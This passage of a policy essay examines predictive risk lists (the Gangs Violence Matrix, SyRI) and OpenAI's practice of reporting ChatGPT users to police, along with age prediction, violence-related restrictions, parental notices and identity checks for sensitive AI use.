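The decline also began in November 2017, a month after the regulator started asking questions and a year before its order. Amnesty and the mayor's office were examining the Matrix at about the same time, so nobody can say whose attention had the most effect, but the police evidently became more careful before anyone forced them to. The change was uneven, with Islington's average list growing from 70 people in 2013 to 185 in 2021.

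The proportion graded green hardly changed and was 65% in 2021. The police had made the list much shorter without concentrating it on the most dangerous people.

A lawsuit led to more change than the regulator's action had. In November 2022 the police settled a case with Liberty, a civil liberties group (Metropolitan Police, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues*, 2022). Liberty said the police had accepted that their use of the Matrix breached the right to private life. The police promised a complete redesign, but later decided to abandon the Matrix and stopped using it on 13 February 2024.

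Its replacement is the Violence Harm Assessment, which the police adapted from an existing tool. It scores people for violent offences, whether or not they belong to a gang. Ffrench and Whitfield, who are critical of both systems, write that people stay on the new list for a limited time and that the police do not share it with partner agencies. Both changes help someone who has stopped offending and is applying for a flat.

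The new list had 1,413 people on it in March 2024, according to figures the Metropolitan Police released in response to an information request. That was 27% fewer than the Matrix had in December 2021, although the Matrix had probably shrunk further by the time it closed. Black people made up 67% of the new list, down from 80%.

The number of children, however, rose. The new list included 413 people under 18, compared with 154 on the Matrix in October 2021, which reversed most of the fall from 445 in 2018. The time limit may explain part of this, since it removes older people whose offences are long past, and so may the decision to stop requiring gang membership.

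### SyRI and The Hague District Court

The Dutch system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication"), looked for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law behind it, which took effect in 2014, allowed officials to combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, debts, benefits, education and health insurance. Parliament passed the law without a debate, although the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the system could not use.

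Local councils and national agencies could ask the social affairs minister to approve a project, which usually covered a particular neighbourhood. A separate agency replaced the names of everyone it covered with codes, linked their files and ran them through a risk model. The ministry's analysts then decoded only the names of people the model had flagged and decided whose cases deserved investigation. The state did not automatically notify these people and could keep their names in a register for up to two years.

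Officials used SyRI in only a few projects, in poorer districts of cities such as Rotterdam and Haarlem. In 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the projects had not uncovered any new cases of fraud.

Several civil rights and privacy groups took the government to court in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society.

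The government argued that fraud undermines support for the welfare state, and that a risk report was only a reason to look more closely and did not itself stop anyone's benefits. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But it held that a risk report by itself had a significant effect on a person's private life, and that a state using such technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

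The law failed that test mainly because the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, on the grounds that fraudsters would adapt. People the model flagged therefore could not check or dispute the reasons. The judges could not check them either, which worried them because officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The model might have been treating poverty or a migrant background as a sign of fraud without anyone outside the government knowing.

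The court also considered whether the intrusion was proportionate. The law allowed officials to link a very large amount of data, and no independent body had to decide beforehand whether a project needed all of it. The court concluded that the legislation breached Article 8 and had no binding force.

This left the government room to try again with a narrower law, published indicators and outside approval. It did not appeal, but in 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials had quietly kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 the Dutch parliament gave final approval to a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law deals mainly with organised and financial crime and with people who have complex care needs, so it does not directly replace SyRI.

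### Evaluation, enforcement and litigation

| | Chicago's list | Gangs Violence Matrix | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 2012 to November 2019 | 2012 to February 2024 | 2014 to February 2020 |
| Outside limit | RAND evaluation, August 2016 | Regulator's order, November 2018; legal settlement, November 2022 | Court judgment, February 2020 |
| Time needed to reach it | 3 years 5 months from the start of the pilot | 13 months from the start of the investigation to the order | 23 months from the start of the case |
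| Time from then until closure | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 3 months after the order; 15 months after the settlement | None |
| Afterwards | Warning scheme continued without scores | Violence Harm Assessment | Similar checks reported in 2022 |

RAND's evaluation was the only one of these interventions that properly tested whether a list reduced crime, and it had the least effect. The researchers had no power to stop the programme, and by the time they finished, the police could say that the model had since changed. A city could avoid this by making continued funding depend on an evaluation of the version in use.

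The British regulator acted the fastest and dealt with the most immediate harm, the uncontrolled sharing. But its case ended once the police had improved their paperwork and security, and the Matrix lasted another four years.

The Dutch court could go further because SyRI had its own law, which the judges could set aside. Even so, the claimants won largely because the government insisted on secrecy. If officials had published a crude but transparent model, the court would have had to decide the harder question of whether a state may search a whole neighbourhood's records for fraud without suspecting anyone in particular.

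## When OpenAI reports ChatGPT users to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police or other authorities over possible violence between July and September 2026. It wrote the rules for these referrals itself, whereas the Dutch fraud checks rested on a law that a court could set aside. In June 2025, OpenAI decided under its rules not to report a Canadian teenager, who killed eight people about eight months later. It had loosened the rules by the end of February 2026.

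### From a flagged chat to a police report

OpenAI described its procedure in an August 2025 blog post. Gizmodo noted that the press was then covering violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*, OpenAI sent the chats of users planning to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies". The team could ban accounts, and tell the police if it saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. OpenAI said it was not reporting users who might harm themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT were so private.

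OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives more detail. Software checks what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, blocklists and AI models that can reason about a conversation. A trained reviewer reads what the software flags and the surrounding conversation, and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and rates their risk using "structured criteria". It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

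A banned user also loses any other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones. They can appeal the ban, but the post doesn't describe a way to appeal a referral to the police. If a reviewer reads a user's chat and dismisses it, the user would probably never find out.

OpenAI has since announced some milder measures. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Whether these pauses widen the net depends on whether they replace bans, as with the 24-hour suspensions for users who look for abuse material. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their child's account over violence.

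The number of reviewers limits how many ChatGPT users OpenAI can report to the police. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. A woman the article calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

Suppose 50 reviewers work 35 hours a week and spend five minutes on each chat. They can read 21,000 chats a week, or about one for every 43,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If the software flags more than that, some chats will wait or go unread unless OpenAI raises the software's threshold or hires more reviewers. Hiring could therefore widen the net without any change in the published rules.

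### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described mass violence to ChatGPT in graphic detail. Employees discussed whether to tell the local police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026). OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar opened another.

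In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot dead her mother and younger stepbrother. She then went to a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where she killed a teacher and five pupils aged 12 or 13, and injured 27 other people before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, writing that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the chats, which was then its threshold for a referral. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but found the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

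The software had therefore worked, at least in June, when it picked out one dangerous person from hundreds of millions of users. The reviewers took the chats seriously enough to consider calling the police. A lower threshold for referring users to the police would have changed what happened to the first account, but scanning more conversations or flagging more users would not have. Better detection of returning users might have given OpenAI a second chance to act.

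The ban may have made Van Rootselaar harder to watch. OpenAI knew the history of the account it closed, and the closure led her to open a new one with no history. A ban that works stops the company from helping a user further, but it does little to protect the people that user may want to hurt.

A referral in June 2025 would have given the Canadian police about eight months to act. They might have visited Van Rootselaar and found the danger, or found no grounds to intervene. The police in Southport received three referrals about the attacker and closed the case each time. OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to give the police the chance at all, and those who wanted to report her were right about how dangerous she was. It is not known how often employees urge a referral for someone who turns out to be harmless, because such cases don't reach the newspapers.

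### How the threshold changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible". Users who are planning violence may not mention all of the target, means and timing in a conversation with ChatGPT, so OpenAI no longer needs all three before it refers someone to the police. She added that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

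According to the letter, OpenAI began working with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and changed its referral procedure over the same period. The change was therefore not simply a response to the shooting. Some parts of it may have come afterwards, since the letter doesn't date them individually. OpenAI also promised further changes, including direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds that the software uses to flag violence.

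OpenAI still describes the risk it looks for as "imminent", but it now seems to use the word more loosely. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban. Her chats may have suggested in June that an attack was near. If they did not, OpenAI is now prepared to report people who might become violent at some unknown time, which is closer to what a teacher does when referring a pupil to Prevent.

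Dropping the requirement for a target, a means and a time helps with people who hide their plans or have not finished making them, but it also brings in a much larger group. Users rarely write that they will shoot their manager on Friday with their father's rifle. Far more people dwell on violence without stating a plan, including horror writers, angry teenagers and people who have just watched a documentary about a massacre.

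In an invented example, 10 users describe a specific plan and five of them intend to carry it out. Another 1,000 dwell on violence without describing a plan, and 10 of those are dangerous. OpenAI could refer only the first group, ask experts to pick the most worrying people from the second group, or refer everyone. In the middle row, the experts choose 100 people, six of whom are dangerous.

| Who is referred | Referrals | Dangerous users referred | Precision |
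|---|---|---|---|
| Only users with a specific plan | 10 | 5 of 15 | 50% |
| Also 100 users chosen by experts | 110 | 11 of 15 | 10% |
| Everyone in both groups | 1,010 | 15 of 15 | 1.5% |

The experts in this example are good at their job, since they find six of the 10 dangerous people while choosing only a tenth of the group. Even so, referrals rise elevenfold, and nine in ten concern harmless people. Stopping six more attacks may justify this, particularly if the police begin with a quiet conversation, but the referrals would be much harder to defend if the police began with an arrest.

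### A farmer in Brazil and a stalking case in Florida

OpenAI announced the figure of more than 200 referrals on 30 October 2026, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about two cases. Rijo (2026) describes both cases in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

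The first concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

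The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that the conversation was fiction, or that ChatGPT suggested the worst ideas and the man went along with them. They could also show that he persisted after ChatGPT tried to dissuade him. In the case of Mark, the father whom Google reported, the rest of his messages cleared him.

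The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the accusation is wrong, a man has spent almost two months in custody and cannot see his son because of something he typed. OpenAI's example shows that a referral can have large consequences, though it is too early to count it as a disrupted plot.

Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the start of his detention at around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. He therefore cannot be one of the roughly 200 people whose referrals the post announced.

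The case also shows that OpenAI has little control over what happens after a referral. It applies its own criteria in California, but the outcome depends on the police and courts in the user's country. The same chat may lead to a home visit in one country and weeks in a cell in another. OpenAI has not said which countries' authorities received its referrals.

The other case is a cyberstalking prosecution in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking can come before serious violence, so a referral may well have been justified. But cyberstalking usually means repeated conduct towards a particular person, who may already know about it and be able to go to the police. A referral is most useful when the intended victim doesn't know about the danger, as in Tumbler Ridge.

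### What the published numbers show

OpenAI's figure is hard to interpret on its own. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October post gives no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by place or outcome, and no count of the accounts OpenAI banned or paused.

These referrals involve a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million in February, so 200 referrals in three months is about one for every 4.5 million users. At that rate, OpenAI would refer roughly one weekly user in 1.1 million over a year, whereas Prevent receives about one referral a year for every 6,000 people in England and Wales. OpenAI would also need about 150 years at the present rate to make as many referrals over violence as it sent reports to the CyberTipline in the first half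 of 2026.

The number of referrals may even be too low. Suppose one in 100,000 weekly users kills someone each year, well below the world's average homicide rate. ChatGPT's users would commit about 2,250 killings every three months, more than 11 times the number of referrals. Most killers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so this isn't an estimate of how many OpenAI misses. But if even one in ten did, they would outnumber the referrals.

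OpenAI also publishes how many requests for user data it receives from governments. These are separate from referrals, which OpenAI initiates. The 2025 figures come from OpenAI's report on government requests, and the 2026 figures come from its transparency page.

| Requests from governments | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account details, such as a name or email address | 224 | 620 | 2.8 times |
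| For content, such as the text of chats | 75 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| In an emergency | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |

The total number of requests of all three kinds rose from 309 to 794. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by a factor of only about 1.5 every six months in the year to February 2026, which explains only part of the increase. The police may have learned that chats make useful evidence. Some requests may also result from OpenAI's referrals, since an officer who receives one may return with a warrant for the rest of the user's account.

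In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of government requests for content and 65% of those for account details, but only one of the ten emergency requests. In its report, OpenAI does not explain why it disclosed no data for the other nine. Some may have concerned people with no account, and in others OpenAI may have doubted that there was an emergency. OpenAI now seems to tell the authorities about dangerous users far more often on its own initiative than in response to emergency requests.

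### Whether the net has widened

The best evidence of widening is OpenAI's letter, because the company would now report an account it chose not to report in June 2025. The same set of chats will therefore lead to more referrals than before, unless OpenAI has narrowed its criteria for referral in some other way. It mentions no such change in the letter or the April post.

OpenAI would have banned many of these users anyway, as it banned Van Rootselaar, so for the company, reporting strengthens the net by adding to a control they already faced. For the police, it widens the net, because they now learn about people who would previously only have lost an account. The widening matters more to users, because losing access to ChatGPT is an inconvenience, while a police investigation can lead to someone losing their job or, as in Brazil, their liberty.

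The increase in referrals does not show how far the net has widened, because growth in the number of users would have increased referrals under the old rules too. OpenAI may also have hired more reviewers, or people may have started telling ChatGPT more about their violent thoughts. Without a figure for 2025, it is impossible to tell how large the increase was or how much each of these causes contributed.

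The small share of users referred to the police is sometimes a good reason not to fear mass reporting, but net-widening concerns growth. Referrals could rise from 20 to 200 and still involve a very small share of users. The share also leaves out everyone whose chats a reviewer read but did not report. Reviewers would have read about 200,000 chats in the third quarter if one in 1,000 led to a referral, but only 4,000 if one in 20 did. Most users have more reason to worry about a stranger reading their chats than about a visit from the police, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to calculate how likely that is to happen.

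Some widening was probably right, because the old threshold failed in the one case where both the seriousness of the chats and the outcome are publicly known, and eight people died. It is not publicly known how many harmless people OpenAI now reports for each dangerous one, because OpenAI has not published the outcomes and may not know them.

### What the law allows and requires

American law allows OpenAI to report a dangerous user but doesn't generally require it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store people's messages can give the contents to the government without a warrant or similar order. It makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbot conversations, but OpenAI's reporting rules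 closely resemble this exception.

The exception is easier to apply to a user who has named a victim and a day than to one who has named neither, because in the second case it is harder to argue that the disclosure cannot wait. By loosening its criteria, OpenAI has therefore moved closer to the limit of what the Act permits. However, the test is what the company honestly believed, so a mistaken referral would not by itself break the law.

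Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes likely future crimes. Suspicion is a lower threshold than a credible and imminent risk. Companies that break the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act does not require companies to look for such crimes, and it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

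Whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service is debatable, since it stores users' conversations but also writes the replies in them. OpenAI publishes yearly transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. If Article 18 applies to chats, OpenAI may have to report a user in Berlin in circumstances where reporting a user in Boston would be optional.

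The nearest American equivalent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

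The police already knew about Poddar in the Tarasoff case, which people usually cite in favour of telling the police. A warning to Tarasoff or her family might have saved her. OpenAI would find it difficult to give such a warning, because it often doesn't know who the intended victim is or how to reach them, and its new criteria don't require the user to have mentioned a victim.

California later narrowed the duty. Since 1985 a therapist there has generally been liable only if the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI no longer requires an identifiable target. The rules differ partly because California's determines when a therapist can be sued for not reporting a danger, while OpenAI's determines when the company will report one. A therapist may still choose to report a less specific danger in some circumstances.

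Applying *Tarasoff* to OpenAI would require a court to treat the company's relationship with its users as similar to a therapist's relationship with patients. A court would have good reasons not to, since a therapist has met the patient, knows some of their history and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has only text from a stranger. But OpenAI's employees read Van Rootselaar's chats and considered the risk she posed, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the danger was not its responsibility.

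Dazed quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying on a podcast that conversations with AI should have "the same concept of privacy" as those with a therapist, whose patients have legal protection that ChatGPT's users lack. Such protection would mainly restrict courts and investigators who demand chats as evidence. It would still allow referrals to the police, because therapists' confidentiality has the exception that *Tarasoff* created. But the comparison, if taken seriously, would support a narrow exception like California's.

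Confidentiality also has a practical purpose. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them, leaving therapists with fewer chances to prevent violence. People with violent thoughts could likewise stop mentioning them to ChatGPT, or move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation. OpenAI would then miss people who might act on those thoughts, and those who only wanted to talk would lose a chance to calm down.

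### Pressure to report more

Nearly all the public pressure on OpenAI is for more referrals. By late September 2026, it faced 37 lawsuits from families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting and one from the province of British Columbia, which alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the killings. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Dupré (2026) counts a total of more than 50 suits against the company over harm to users and others.

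On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they complained that many AI platforms fail to flag or end dangerous conversations or to alert the police. They want the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others.

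The prosecutors' letter covers suicidal users as well as violent ones. One of its examples is a 14-year-old boy in Florida who shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a chatbot made by Character.AI, another of the companies. If OpenAI began referring suicidal users, it would end the exception it made in August 2025 and cover a much larger group, since suicide is more common than murder in the United States. A crisis team would be better than the police for most of them, though many areas don't have one that can come immediately.

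A mandatory policy would also remove some of the judgment that OpenAI's reviewers now use. Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence shows the danger, because it left the school at Fairview little discretion in responding to a girl's joke. But discretion failed in the Tumbler Ridge case, and the prosecutors are right that a company can currently decide not to contact the police without anyone outside it ever learning why.

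OpenAI risks far less from a mistaken referral than from a missed one. Someone it wrongly reports may not know where the police got their information, and the emergency exception protects a company that acted in good faith. In Takáts's model of bank reporting, a similar imbalance makes banks report too much. OpenAI has some reasons to hold back that banks lack, since its customers can easily leave for a competitor if they think it informs on them, and each referral takes up the time of a small team. Two hundred referrals a quarter does not seem like many. But the 37 lawsuits are recent and may lead OpenAI to report more people, since none of the families is suing over a report it made.

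### What public reporting could limit

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The report will cover how the company detects and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples, "relevant data" and "meaningful findings", though OpenAI will decide which findings are meaningful. As Rijo notes, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or chats ended, or error rates for its age prediction.

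The most useful figures would show how many users the software flagged, how many had a chat read by a person, how many OpenAI banned and investigated, and how many it referred to the police. A rise in referrals with no rise in flags would suggest that reviewers had become quicker to call the police. A rise in both would suggest more users, more dangerous users or more sensitive software.

Publishing only the number of referrals could do harm by encouraging OpenAI to refer more people. OpenAI already presents its 200 referrals as an achievement, and a company that has to publish a number every six months may prefer it to go up. The English police had a similar incentive when every reprimand counted towards their target. Publishing outcomes as well would reduce this risk, because readers could see how many referrals led nowhere. OpenAI would need the police to tell it what came of its referrals,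 and American agencies have rarely done this for banks that file reports.

Other limits would protect the individual user. OpenAI could again require that a threat be specific, as the framework in *Between 988 and 911* does. EFF has long urged technology companies to tell users when a government asks for their data. OpenAI could likewise tell users about its own referrals after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the police showed that this would endanger someone or damage an investigation. A person like the Brazilian farmer could then check what OpenAI had sent. OpenAI could also make it a rule to send both sides of the conversation.

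The Community Safety Report will start with July 2026, at least four months after OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its referral criteria, so even a thorough report will never show what that change did. OpenAI has already checked one of the accounts it banned for violence in June 2025 against today's rules. It could estimate the effect of the change by checking all of them and counting how many it would refer.

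## How AI companies sort users by predicted age and risk

OpenAI refers very few ChatGPT users to the police, but it restricts many more without contacting anyone. It estimates users' ages and gives those who seem to be under 18 a more limited version of ChatGPT. It is also introducing rules that make ChatGPT more guarded when a user's recent chats show signs of violence. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. Both companies also ask some users to prove who they are before using a model for sensitive work.

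### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Before 2026, a 14-year-old who gave a false date of birth could use the adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the model the company introduced in January to find such users. The model uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. According to the current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, it may also use the general topics of the user's chats.

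The prediction can override the date of birth a user has given. If the model is unsure, the user gets the version for minors. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. In August 2026, it named the version for minors ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and carries no advertisements.

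An adult whom the model misclassifies as a minor can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the material within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. It continues to predict everyone else's, so an adult can lose the full version after using it for months. Verification is not open to every account, though some adults might prefer to show a document once rather than have OpenAI study their habits.

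Adults complained during the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one who would rather cancel a subscription than send a selfie. Biometric Update, a trade publication, points out that the correction process relies on facial biometrics, although OpenAI does not label it that way. An adult therefore has to give up some privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake.

The only reported error rate is for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so the error would have affected some 12 million. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's announcement of new safety rules in October 2026 gives no figure for adults misclassified as minors.

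The opposite mistake, treating adults as minors, could easily affect more people, because ChatGPT has about eight adult users for every minor. Suppose the system finds 88 million of the 100 million minors and wrongly restricts 5% of 800 million adults. It would put 40 million adults in the teenage version, and its precision, the share of restricted users who are minors, would be 69%. If it wrongly restricted only 1% of adults, it would affect 8 million of them and its precision would be 92%. Even 69% is far higher than any detector of violent users could achieve, because killers are much rarer than minors.

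Age prediction widens the net on purpose, since it restricts people who never said they were under 18. OpenAI has reasons to err in either direction. It loses advertising income when it puts an adult in the teenage version, but if it puts a minor in the adult version, the minor could be harmed and the family could sue.

### The October 2026 rules

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced restrictions that it would begin introducing over the following few weeks. Under one that applies to all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the same information is elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack or describe how the attacker obtained weapons (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs.

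This limit applies "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so a historian of school shootings is refused the same information as a would-be imitator. OpenAI can apply it without predicting anything about either of them. The limit makes ChatGPT less useful but doesn't bring anyone under closer supervision, so it is not net-widening in Cohen's sense.

If a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. This rule is a crude risk score, because what a user writes in one chat can change the answer to a different question days later. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs. A user who gets a vague answer may be unable to tell whether the cause is the question, an earlier chat or a mistaken guess about their age. The rule strengthens the net by adding restrictions for users whose chats OpenAI's software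 already scans.

OpenAI will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. If the system mistakes an adult locksmith for a 16-year-old, he could lose answers about alarms until he sends a selfie. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult would still get those answers. Errors in age prediction used to affect mainly sexual or violent content, but they will now also affect information about weapons and security systems.

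According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI plans to end chats that dwell on violence, and to pause accounts after several such chats, for users of all ages. A pause has one advantage over a ban, which is that a user who waits it out returns to an account whose history OpenAI can still see. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge opened a new account with no history after OpenAI closed her old one.

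The software ends the chat automatically, so no employee has to read it first. This protects privacy, but it also means that no one checks whether the user was, for example, writing a novel. Someone using ChatGPT to calm down would lose the conversation at a bad moment.

### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI began sending safety notices to parents in September 2025. Parents receive them only if they and their teenager have both agreed to link their accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager later unlinks them. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the announcement of its parental controls, explains that software looks for signs of self-harm and a small team reviews the case. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert. The company expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and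 alert a parent" than to stay silent.

The grounds for a notice have since grown. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). It tried to keep this change narrow by excluding fiction, games, political discussion and general anger. It announced notices about eating disorders in August, and in October it was working on notices about paused accounts. Each addition is easy to defend, but together they mean a parent who linked accounts to hear about self-harm may now receive notices about several other matters.

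These notices create a different net, because parents now take part in supervision that used to involve only OpenAI, although they do not receive the chats. Many teenagers are much better off hearing from a worried parent than from a police officer. But a notice could make matters worse if the parent is causing the distress, and OpenAI's reviewers may have no way of knowing that.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional equivalent for adults that began in May. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send a notice, and aim to do so in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but leaves out what the user wrote.

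Because the user can remove the contact at any time, the scheme is far more voluntary than a Prevent referral, which leaves a police record even if the person refuses support. But it misses people who have nobody to name and those who remove their contact before a crisis.

### Evidence that ChatGPT protects too little

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, thinks OpenAI has done too little to protect teenagers. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and in October 2026 called the product an "unacceptable risk" for all children under 18. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to direct the user to crisis help in more than one in four cases that called for it.

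The researchers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Waiting for a pattern probably reduces false alarms, but a teenager may be in danger on the first day. Parents who rely on the alerts could be worse off than parents who know they won't receive any.

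Age prediction also failed in tests, where accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. OpenAI may have a point, since a researcher's test account lacks the habits of a real 13-year-old, but that hardly explains why stating an age made no difference.

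Common Sense does not seem hostile to OpenAI. AI companies provide some of the institute's funding, although it says they have no influence over its results. In 2025, one of the organisation's directors called OpenAI's parental controls "a good starting point".

The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. The present system could not do that if it still misses 12% of minors, because about 12 million minors would remain on ChatGPT. The surest alternative would be to make every user prove their age, so protecting children better could lead to hundreds of millions of adults having to show their face or a document to use the chatbot.

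### Identity checks for cybersecurity and biology

Companies want to know more about their users than their age. A security engineer testing her employer's server may write much the same prompt as a criminal who wants to steal data from it. A virologist may ask the same question about a pathogen as someone who hopes to spread it. A filter that checks only the prompt will either block both the legitimate user and the malicious one or let both through.

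Companies have therefore begun to approve particular users. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme under which security professionals who verify their identity face fewer restrictions. Anthropic introduced filters against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and can exempt customers it has vetted. It has also started asking for identity documents in "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities, according to *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of its help page.

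A legitimate researcher blocked by a filter can rephrase the question, use another tool or apply for approval. Approval is easiest to get for someone whose employer the company recognises. Students and independent security researchers have less evidence that their work is legitimate, although independent researchers find many software flaws. Approval gives users more freedom but also ties their sensitive work to a verified name, which makes it easier to supervise.

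These schemes could also widen the net indirectly. A company has less reason to worry that its filter is too strict if it can tell researchers who complain to apply for approval. Police officers in the diversion programmes were similarly tempted to sanction trivial cases they might otherwise have let go, because the sanction was easy to impose.

In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that classifiers screening for help with weapons raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, they described an improved version that refused about 0.05% of traffic.

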